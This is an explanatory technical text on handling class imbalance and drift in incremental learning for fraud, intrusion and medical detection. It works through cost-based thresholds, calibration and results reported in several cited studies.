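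1. Take the negatives from the most recent batch only, and every positive seen so far.
2. Split the negatives at random into separate groups, so that each negative is in exactly one.
3. Add all the positives to each group, train a model on each group, and average the models' predictions.

On the first autumn day, the bank has 9,980 ordinary payments and 1,020 frauds. If the ordinary payments are split into ten groups, each model trains on 998 of them and all 1,020 frauds. The classes are then nearly balanced, and together the models still use every ordinary payment. Because the groups are separate, the models are also more likely to make errors on different payments, so averaging cancels some of the errors.

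The weakness is that old positives may no longer look like new ones. The spring frauds outnumber the autumn ones by 50 to 1, and balancing the two classes doesn't correct this imbalance within the fraud class. The table shows how the choice of stored frauds affects the nearest-average detector.

| Frauds used for training | Average fraud | Recall on autumn frauds | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
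| 1,000 from spring | (2, 2) | 50% | 8% |
| 1,000 from spring, 20 from autumn | (2, 1.96) | 51% | 8% |
| The same, with equal weight for each season | (2, 1) | 75% | 13% |
| 20 from autumn and the 159 spring frauds most like them | (2, 0.42) | 83% | 15% |
| A very large number from autumn | (2, 0) | 84% | 16% |

The fourth row keeps only the spring frauds that are closer to the autumn average than to the spring average, about 16% of them. Several methods reviewed by Wang, Minku and Yao select old samples in a similar way. HUWRS.IP, for example, uses a simple probabilistic classifier to find past minority samples that resemble the current ones. Wang, Minku and Yao object that such samples may not exist.

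The choice of similarity measure can also make the method fail. If the bank measured amounts in units ten times smaller, the distance between the spring and autumn averages would rise from 2 to 20, while an average ordinary payment would still be only 2 away from the autumn frauds. The rule would then classify nearly every spring fraud as unlike the autumn ones, although both begin with a card test.

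In this two-number example, 20 autumn frauds alone would do almost as well as the fourth row, because two averages are easy to estimate. The extra samples help more with real payment records, which have many more measurements.

A system can train on selected samples and still store the rest. Callies and colleagues warn that samples which look like outliers may later turn out to represent a changing class, so a method that discards them early can lose evidence it will need. The bank could keep all 1,000 spring frauds and choose among them again whenever it retrains.

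### Bringing back old models

A developer can also store earlier models for changes that recur, as Aguiar, Krawczyk and Cano recommend. If the new data only resemble the old, they would use the old knowledge as a starting point for retraining. ESOS-ELM, another method in the 2017 review, keeps such a pool of models. When its alarm signals a change, it builds a new model and also brings back any stored model that performs better than the current ones.

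Sun and colleagues argue that a returning class is a different problem from a returning concept. For example, when tweets about Christmas come back, the other topics have changed, so no old model of the whole stream fits. Their method, CBCE, keeps a separate model for each class, which distinguishes that class from all others. Each model trains on every sample of its own class and a roughly equal number of randomly selected samples from the other classes. CBCE predicts the class whose model gives the highest score.

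If a class stays absent for about 1,000 consecutive samples, CBCE stops using its model but keeps it in storage. The first labelled sample of the returning class reactivates the model. Each model has its own DDM alarm, which triggers a reset if the class has changed too much.

On the tweet stream in which "Christmas" vanished and returned, the geometric mean of the recalls averaged 0.63 for CBCE, 0.52 for nearest neighbours in a sliding window, and 0.46 for ECSM, which deletes the models of vanished classes. All three used windows or batches of 1,364 tweets. On a stream with 20 topics, many of them changing, no method reached 0.06 at any batch size. The topic counts were so uneven that most methods had zero recall on at least one class nearly all the time.

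The rule for declaring a class absent works better for tweets than for fraud. If one payment in 500 is fraudulent, 13.5% of the gaps between frauds are longer than 1,000 payments. CBCE would put the fraud model in storage almost three times a day even in spring, and it would miss the next fraud each time. Sun and colleagues say the threshold depends on the application.

They switch off the model because an outdated boundary can assign samples of a newly emerged class to the old class. The bank might accept that risk, because a fraud model that stayed on all summer would catch half of the autumn frauds from the first day.

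*Resilient Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) also reports that its method recovers performance when earlier conditions return in a stream that is both imbalanced and changing.

### What large comparisons found

The 2017 study by Wang and colleagues compared ten methods on streams of 3,000 samples that change after the first 1,500. In one pair of streams, a sine curve separates the two classes. In the other pair, called SEA, the class depends on whether the sum of two numbers exceeds a threshold. In each pair, one stream changes suddenly and the other gradually. The table shows minority-class recall after a sudden change for online bagging alone, with adaptive oversampling (OOB), and with oversampling plus the DDM-OCI alarm.

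| What changed | Stream | Online bagging | With oversampling | With oversampling and alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class shares | Sine | 17.0% | 69.9% | 4.9% |
| Class shares | SEA | 32.4% | 51.5% | 14.6% |
| Appearance of the majority class | Sine | 0.0% | 69.6% | 3.6% |
| Appearance of the majority class | SEA | 13.0% | 47.7% | 14.4% |
| The rule that separates the classes | Sine | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
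| The rule that separates the classes | SEA | 15.2% | 28.7% | 11.0% |

Oversampling helped in every row, but adding the DDM-OCI alarm undid most or all of the gain. With oversampling, DDM-OCI raised one to 14 false alarms per run in these six streams, and each one reset the model. An alarm based on the area under the ROC curve detected almost none of the true changes when combined with oversampling, so it rarely reset the model and did about as well as oversampling alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that imbalance affects performance more than the other kinds of change do, and that developers should deal with it first. A well-timed alarm can still help, and the ROC-based alarm improved on oversampling alone on a fast-changing stream of real tweets.

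The study is weaker evidence about the fraud case because no class disappears in its artificial streams, and the researchers switched off the part of ESOS-ELM that stores old models. Its tests of changed appearance also altered only the majority class, whereas the autumn frauds are a changed minority class. The closest match is the sine stream in the fifth row, where the two classes swap places and no method exceeded 4% recall on the minority class.

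Aguiar and colleagues point out that this study used only seven data sets. Their own survey tested 24 algorithms, 19 of them designed for imbalance, on 515 streams. Of the streams, 478 were artificial and 37 came from real or partly real data. Ninety had more than two classes. The streams included changing class ratios, changing concepts and minority samples deep among the majority.

Callies and colleagues used the survey's results to choose two strong competitors for PAI-KNN, CSARF and SMOTE-OB. CSARF combines decision trees and gives more weight to errors on the minority class when it predicts, while SMOTE-OB trains its trees on both real and artificial minority samples. In the comparison, CSARF and PAI-KNN both traded accuracy for a high geometric mean of recalls.

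### When the labels arrive late

The survey used only fully labelled streams. Most experiments of this kind reveal each label right after the prediction, but a bank often learns of a fraud only when the customer disputes the payment. In *When Does Oversampling Help?*, Awad and Sengar (2026) tested 15 classifiers, nine of which used oversampling, on six artificial and six real streams with delayed labels.

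One study compared oversampling with re-evaluation, which scores a sample still awaiting its label again after the model has trained on labels that arrived in the meantime. Re-evaluation recovered the accuracy lost to label delay on streams with active drift but had no effect on stable ones. On real data, oversampling gave a statistically detectable gain over re-evaluation in only one configuration. Recommendations based on the artificial streams did not hold on the real ones.

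This suggests that the large gains from oversampling in the 2017 study are an unsafe guide for a bank. It doesn't contradict those gains, because the study provided labels immediately and compared oversampling with a learner that had no other help. Awad and Sengar also warn that oversampling can do harm when labels are late, because it multiplies outdated minority samples. For example, interpolating between two frauds from spring creates an artificial fraud that also resembles those from spring, which reinforces the old boundary.

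Suppose every label takes 30 days to arrive. In autumn, 600 frauds pass before the bank gets its first label for the altered pattern. Re-evaluation helps little, because a fraud committed on day five gets a better score only when the labels from days one to four arrive, at most four days before its own label. If the bank has kept the spring detector running, that detector flags about half of the new frauds on the first day. The bank can then call those customers and have labelled samples of the altered pattern within hours.

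## The cost of missing a rare event

On a spring day with 10,000 payments, the bank's nearest-average detector catches about 18 of the 20 frauds and stops 785 honest payments. Whether that is acceptable depends on the bank's aim. Rebalancing a classifier can serve three aims, each of which requires a different threshold. The table compares them for these payments, using the true probability of fraud. The last column assumes a missed fraud is as bad as 50 false alarms, which is an invented figure.

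| Aim | Flag a payment if its fraud probability exceeds | Frauds caught | False alarms | Wrong decisions | Cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average recall | 0.2% | 18.4 | 785 | 787 | 864 |
| Most correct predictions | 50% | 4.3 | 1.5 | 17 | 785 |
| Lowest total cost | 2% | 14.5 | 129 | 135 | 403 |

The nearest-average detector follows the rule in the first row, which here has 92% recall on both frauds and honest payments. The rule that makes the fewest mistakes lets almost 16 frauds through every day. The cheapest rule makes about eight times as many mistakes but costs half as much.

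On a balanced test set such as CIFAR-100's, the first two aims lead to the same rule, so tuning a correction on it optimizes average recall whether or not the developer wants that.

### The threshold formula

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the rule for the lowest cost. Let p be the probability that an event belongs to the rare class, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the event costs (1 − p) × c_FA on average, where c_FA is the cost of a false alarm. Letting it through costs p × c_miss. Flagging is cheaper if

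$$p > \frac{c_{\text{FA}}}{c_{\text{FA}}+c_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a missed fraud costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the bank should stop any payment with more than a 1/51 (about 2%) chance of being fraudulent, even one that is 97% likely to be honest. If the costs are equal, the threshold is 50%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the bank only needs to estimate how many false alarms cost as much as one missed fraud.

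The developer computes the expected cost of each possible decision and picks the decision with the lowest. Suppose a network assigns a retina photograph probabilities of 85% for healthy, 12% for mild disease and 3% for severe disease. Sending a severe case home costs 100 units, sending a mild case home costs 2, and referring a healthy patient costs 1. The expected cost is 0.12 × 2 + 0.03 × 100 = 3.24 for sending this patient home and 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 for a referral, so the patient should see a specialist.

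Elkan warns that it is easy to write down contradictory costs. In a widely used set of German loan data, lending to a customer who defaults has a cost of 5, rejecting one who would have repaid has a cost of 1, and rejecting one who would have defaulted has no cost. But the bank has the same money after either rejection, so both should have the same cost. The mistake doesn't change the decisions, since under either version the bank should reject anyone with more than a one in six chance of default. It does distort the totals when the mix of customers changes, because lost profit is counted as a cost but earned profit isn't counted.

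### When the cost depends on the amount

Elkan also gives a card-payment example in which the bank loses the whole amount x of an approved fraud and earns 2% of x on an approved honest payment. Refusing an honest payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraud brings a benefit of $20 because it may prevent further fraud. The bank should then refuse a payment if the probability p that it is fraudulent is above (20 + 0.02x)/(40 + 1.02x).

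Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, derived a similar rule for orders at Amazon, where a person investigates suspicious ones. For an order of value v, with profit margin m, investigation cost c, a cost f for annoying an honest customer, and a loss of 1 − m of the order's value on each fraud that slips through, the threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{vm + c + f}{v + f}$$

The last column of the table uses invented costs of $5 per investigation and $20 per annoyed customer, and a margin of 10%.

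| Amount | Elkan's example: refuse above | Amazon's formula: investigate above |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 40% | 87% |
| $50 | 23% | 43% |
| $500 | 5.5% | 14% |
| $5,000 | 2.3% | 10% |

Butler and colleagues reject the simpler rule of investigating whenever price times fraud probability is high, because it would delay nearly every expensive order from an honest customer. Their formula treats an investigated honest order as a lost sale. If the customer still gets the goods after the check, the fraud probability that justifies investigating a $500 order drops from 14% to about 5%, so this assumption matters more than a small error in the costs.

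Butler and colleagues give more weight to orders near the threshold when they update the detector, because they expect fraudsters to probe the system and settle just below that threshold.

### Thresholds for a rebalanced detector

The formula needs the probability at the frequencies in use. A developer who trained on balanced data can apply the log-ratio correction and then compare the result with the threshold, or do both in one step. If q is the probability from the rebalanced detector, the rule is to flag when

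$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{c_{\text{FA}}}{c_{\text{miss}}}\times\frac{\text{odds of the rare class in training}}{\text{odds of the rare class in use}}$$

Suppose one event in 1,000 is an attack, the developer trained the detector on equal numbers of attacks and normal events, and a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms. The right-hand side is 1/50 × 999, or about 20, so the detector should flag an event only if q is above 95%. If the developer forgot the correction and applied the 2% threshold to q, the detector would flag any event with more than about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being an attack, which could be nearly every event.

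With the usual 50% threshold, a detector trained on balanced classes minimizes the expected harm from its errors only if a miss is as many times worse than a false alarm as there are common cases for each rare one. If there are 999 common cases for every rare one, balancing the classes amounts to assuming that a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

A developer can also account for the costs by changing the training set. Elkan proved that, to keep the 50% threshold, the developer should multiply the number of common samples by c_FA/c_miss. With 100 attacks, 99,900 harmless events and a cost ratio of 1/50, that leaves 1,998 harmless events. But Elkan also argued that changing the class balance has little effect on the classifiers produced by standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods. Elkan recommended training on the data as they are, estimating probabilities, and applying the costs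 afterwards, which also avoids retraining when the costs change.

An incremental learner can't follow that advice exactly, because most of the old data are gone. It can still keep misclassification costs out of training by correcting its predicted probabilities to match the class frequencies in deployment and then applying the threshold.

### Why the probabilities have to be accurate

A detector is calibrated if events that receive a probability of 2% are positive 2% of the time. If an overconfident network's log-odds are twice as large as they should be, an event with a true probability of 5% gets 0.3%, which is below the 2% threshold for flagging. The network would flag only events with a true probability above 12%, even though it ranks all events perfectly.

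Resampling damages calibration even when it improves other measures. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) trained random forests and gradient-boosted trees on five public data sets with imbalance ratios from 1.9 to 70. The calibration error is the average gap, across ten bands of predictions, between the predicted and actual share of positives. SMOTE, a resampling method, creates artificial rare samples by interpolating between real ones.

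| Training | Calibration error | Area under the ROC curve | F1 on the rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data as given | 0.052 | 0.850 | 0.530 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 | 0.555 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 | 0.546 |
| SMOTE, then recalibration | 0.021 | 0.848 | 0.511 |

Undersampling has the best F1 but by far the worst-calibrated probabilities. On the data set with a ratio of 70 to 1, it raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the training set of only about 50 samples, because a balanced random subsample of the same size did equally badly. But undersampling also produces a balanced random subsample, so that test can't separate the effect of the small training set from the effect of the wrong class frequencies, which could explain most of the error.

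The recalibration in the last row uses held-out data to fit an S-shaped curve that maps scores to probabilities. It lowered F1 because F1 depends on the 50% threshold, which is the wrong threshold if a miss is worse than a false alarm. The formula that corrects probabilities for class frequencies works after undersampling but not after SMOTE, because SMOTE's artificial samples also change the distribution of the rare class's features.

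Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, found the same pattern in medicine. They retrained risk models on ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients, with and without balancing the classes. Oversampling and SMOTE slightly lowered the area under the ROC curve, and undersampling made no significant difference. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, got worse by 0.029 to 0.080. For comparison, if 4% of patients have a disease, a model that predicts a 4% risk for everyone scores 0.038. Andersen and colleagues add that changing the decision threshold of a calibrated model can often provide the extra recall that people want from resampling.

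These results show that a developer who balances the classes should recalibrate the model before using a cost threshold. They come from clinical models that could train on every patient, so balancing may still be useful in incremental learning, where few samples are stored.

Checking calibration at low probabilities takes many events. If a detector is calibrated, about ten of 500 events that it assigns a 2% probability will be positive, and the 95% interval for the true share will then run from 1.1% to 3.6%. A developer who holds out two or three exemplars per old class can't check calibration for each class separately.

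Instead of relying on the probabilities, a developer can try every score as a threshold on validation data. Elkan recommends this for classifiers that rank well but give extreme probabilities. But in incremental learning the scores change with every training step, so the developer has to repeat the search after each one, and again whenever fraud becomes more or less common.

### Two detectors and 100,000 events

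Suppose a network carries 100,000 events, of which 100 are attacks. A sensitive detector has 90% recall and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless events. A strict detector has 60% recall and raises false alarms on 0.1%. Costs are given as multiples of the cost of one false alarm.

| | Sensitive detector | Strict detector | No detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| False alarms | 999 | 100 | 0 |
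| Precision | 8% | 38% | Undefined |
| Cost if a miss costs 10 | 1,099 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Cost if a miss costs 30 | 1,299 | 1,300 | 3,000 |
| Cost if a miss costs 50 | 1,499 | 2,100 | 5,000 |
| Cost if a miss costs 200 | 2,999 | 8,100 | 20,000 |

The sensitive detector catches 30 more attacks but raises 899 more false alarms, so its total cost is lower only if a miss costs more than about 30 times as much as a false alarm. This agrees with the threshold formula, since 3.2% of the 929 extra alerts are attacks and the threshold is 3.2% when a miss costs 30 times as much as a false alarm. If a miss costs 10 times as much, the sensitive detector is worse than having no detector.

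The break-even point depends on how common attacks are. With ten attacks instead of 100, the sensitive detector would catch three more attacks but raise 900 more false alarms, so a miss would have to be 300 times as bad as a false alarm to justify using it. On a balanced test with 100 attacks and 100 harmless events, it would catch 30 more attacks and raise about one more false alarm, so it would look better under almost any weighting of misses against false alarms. The break-even estimate of 30 is rough, because with only 100 attacks, each measured recall is uncertain by up to ten points.

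### Intrusion detection with benign traffic in every step

In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recognise attacks, with the classes split over four steps. They used 1.14 million recorded network connections from a 2017 benchmark, covering benign traffic and seven kinds of attack. They included benign traffic in every step, since a real network always carries it, whereas earlier studies included it only in the first. The table gives results after the last step.

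| Training | Accuracy | Macro-averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|
| In sequence, no replay | 77.1% | 35.4% |
| iCaRL, 2,000 exemplars | 94.7% | 72.4% |
| Replay, 1% of each class stored | 99.8% | 96.4% |
| Replay, 10% of each class stored | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| All data at once | 99.6% | 98.0% |

Accuracy is misleading in the first row. Benign traffic and the two attacks from the last step make up 77.1% of the test connections. A network that recognised these and let every earlier attack pass as benign would have an accuracy of 77.1% and a macro-averaged F1 of about 36%. The reported figures are almost identical, so the network probably missed about 98% of all the attacks in the test. When benign traffic appeared only in the first step, accuracy without replay was 0.5%, which made the failure obvious.

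Replay worked very well by both measures, but the study gives no per-class recall for it. At 99.9% accuracy, the network with the larger memory misclassified about 250 test connections. The total cost would be 250 if all were false alarms at 1 each, or 12,500 if all were misses at 50 each.

The rarest attack, Heartbleed, has seven training connections and two test connections. Missing one of the two test connections would lower the macro-averaged F1 by about four points, more than the gap between the two memory sizes. Heartbleed also arrives in the last step, so the experiment does not test whether the network forgets its rarest class.

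Ariffin and colleagues store the same percentage of every class in memory, although they describe the memory as class-balanced. At 1%, that is about 5,200 benign connections and only 35 from one of the rarer attacks. Storing the same number of samples from each class, as in class-balanced replay, would keep more examples of the rare attacks.

The stored samples can themselves cause misses. Ariffin and colleagues simulated an attacker who alters these samples to plant a timing pattern labelled as benign. At least 95% of the attacks that carried the pattern passed as benign in every measurement the researchers considered valid, but overall accuracy stayed above 97%, so someone monitoring only accuracy would hardly notice.

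### New diseases and new hospitals

Medical studies of incremental learning report accuracy and related averages but not the cost of a missed disease. In *Addressing Imbalance for Class Incremental Learning in Medical Image Classification*, Hao, Ni and colleagues (2024) added new diseases in steps, with 20 exemplars per class. Of their 10,015 photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion, 67% belonged to the largest class and about 1% to the smallest.

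The method combines distillation with a logit-adjusted loss that has an extra factor α for old classes, and a penalty that pushes old and new classes apart. Starting with three lesion types and adding two per step, it averaged 85.0% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for the best earlier method and 76.3% for iCaRL. Most of the gain came from the loss, which raised accuracy from 67.6% to 83.6% when it replaced ordinary cross-entropy, before the penalty was added. On retina photographs, the lead over the earlier method was 0.9 points, well within the variation between the three runs.

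Hao and colleagues average accuracy over groups of classes, so high accuracy on a common class can hide low accuracy on a rare one in the same group. The first step of their retina example covers healthy eyes and two milder stages of disease. If the test images follow the training proportions, a network that labeled every image healthy would score 77% on that step.

The α values chosen for the best average accuracy were 0.5 on the skin data and 0.3 on the retina data. But α also weights the errors, so at 0.5, missing an old class counts as twice as bad as missing a new one. A hospital with estimates of the harm from missing each disease could use them to set α instead.

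Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Recur*, studied a different problem, in which the diseases stay the same but the images come from one new hospital after another. Their method, ToRe, stores no old samples. It keeps a pretrained eye network frozen, trains a small module for each hospital, and picks the module whose hospital's images most resemble the new image. The table gives results for detecting age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the retina, across three data sets. Balanced accuracy is the average recall of the healthy and the diseased class, so guessing gives 50%.

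| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| S-Prompts | 75.7% | 51.8% |
| L2P | 80.0% | 56.2% |
| HiDe-LoRA | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| ToRe | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| All data at once | 85.5% | 79.5% |

Calling every eye healthy would give an accuracy of about 78% on average if the test sets have the same proportions as the full data. S-Prompts and L2P are close to that, and their balanced accuracy shows that they hardly detect the disease. HiDe-LoRA is only two points better than L2P in accuracy but 22 points better in balanced accuracy. ToRe leads HiDe-LoRA by 3.7 points in accuracy and 0.7 in balanced accuracy, so most of its gain came from eyes in the common class.

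On a second task with five stages of diabetic eye disease, ToRe reached a balanced accuracy of 55.3%. Training on all the data at once reached only 56.5%, so forgetting explains very little of the low average recall. Balanced accuracy also weights every stage equally, although missing the most advanced stage would be worse than missing a mild one.

The intrusion, skin and retina studies all use archived data, so none of them documents harm from a deployed system.

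### Card fraud

Fraud researchers more often measure errors in money, though they usually assume the costs. *SecureBank* (2025) explicitly assumes for its experiment that a missed fraud costs as much as 50 false alarms, and tries every validation score as a threshold. The threshold with the lowest cost caught 85 frauds, missed 13 and raised 34 false alarms, for a recall of 87% and a cost of 34 + 13 × 50 = 684. Misses account for 95% of that cost, and one more or one fewer would change the total by 50, which is more than all 34 false alarms combined. With only 98 frauds, the best threshold could easily differ on another sample.

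Butler and colleagues report the only losses from a working system. Amazon uses their method in production, and their plot shows lower fraud losses with the method than without it after it went live. This is evidence that setting thresholds by cost and updating the detector can reduce losses, but it doesn't separate the two effects or measure the harm a forgotten type of fraud would do.

*Incremental Feature Learning For Infinite Data* (2021) notes that fraud detectors must not store large numbers of transactions because the data are confidential, so banks do face the memory problem. It cites an estimate of $28.65 billion in worldwide card-fraud losses for 2019. That total covers all card fraud, and nobody has measured how much of it comes from detectors forgetting old fraud patterns.

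### Reviewers with limited time

People who run detectors object that higher recall gives their reviewers too many false alarms. At 8% precision, 92% of the sensitive detector's alerts are false. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) describes how large numbers of alerts, frequent false alarms and time pressure wear down security analysts' attention.

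The threshold formula includes the time spent on false alarms, but it assumes that every false alarm is equally harmful and that reviewers recognise every attack the detector flags. If analysts recognise 95% of the attacks among the strict detector's 160 alerts, they stop 57 attacks. If fatigue lowers that rate below 63% on the sensitive detector's 1,089 alerts, they stop fewer than 57, so more attacks get through despite the sensitive detector's higher recall.

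Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated three fixed decision rules on recorded network traffic rather than testing this on analysts. They assumed that a miss costs as much as ten false alarms, which puts the threshold for escalating an alert at 9.1%. Their cost-based rule had a much lower cost than thresholds of 50% and 70%, as the formula predicts when misses are weighted this heavily. They also added a safety rule that escalates uncertain alerts, those with probabilities of 45% to 55%, even below the threshold. This rule has no effect at these costs because all such alerts are already above 9.1%.

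If reviewers can handle only a fixed number of alerts, the order of the alerts matters more than the threshold. Reviewers with time for 160 alerts would find about 13 attacks if they picked at random from the sensitive detector's list, compared with 60 from the strict detector's list. If they start with the highest scores, the longer list does no harm because they reach the extra alerts last. Butler and colleagues prepare good settings in advance so that Amazon can switch between them when the number of available investigators changes.

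*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that raises a small fixed number of alerts per day. Investigators check them, and their findings become new training labels. One model learns from old transactions whose labels have settled, and another learns from this recent feedback. Because alerts are limited, nobody reviews a returning type of fraud if it gets low scores, and the feedback model gets no labels for it. Reviewing a few lower-scoring payments each day would reduce that risk.

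Sometimes no threshold makes individual review worthwhile. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) examines fraud detection for AI agents that make payments. The median payment in production was $0.007, and a human review was assumed to cost $1.00, about 143 times as much. Running the detector on the test payments cost 7.2 times the money it protected. At ten cents per review, it still cost 1.3 times that amount. When the median payment was above roughly $0.50, missed fraud cost more than reviews, and the total cost settled at about a fifth of the money protected. For the tiny payments, *Agentic Commerce Bench* proposes collecting evidence across many payments and having a person review the agent that makes them.
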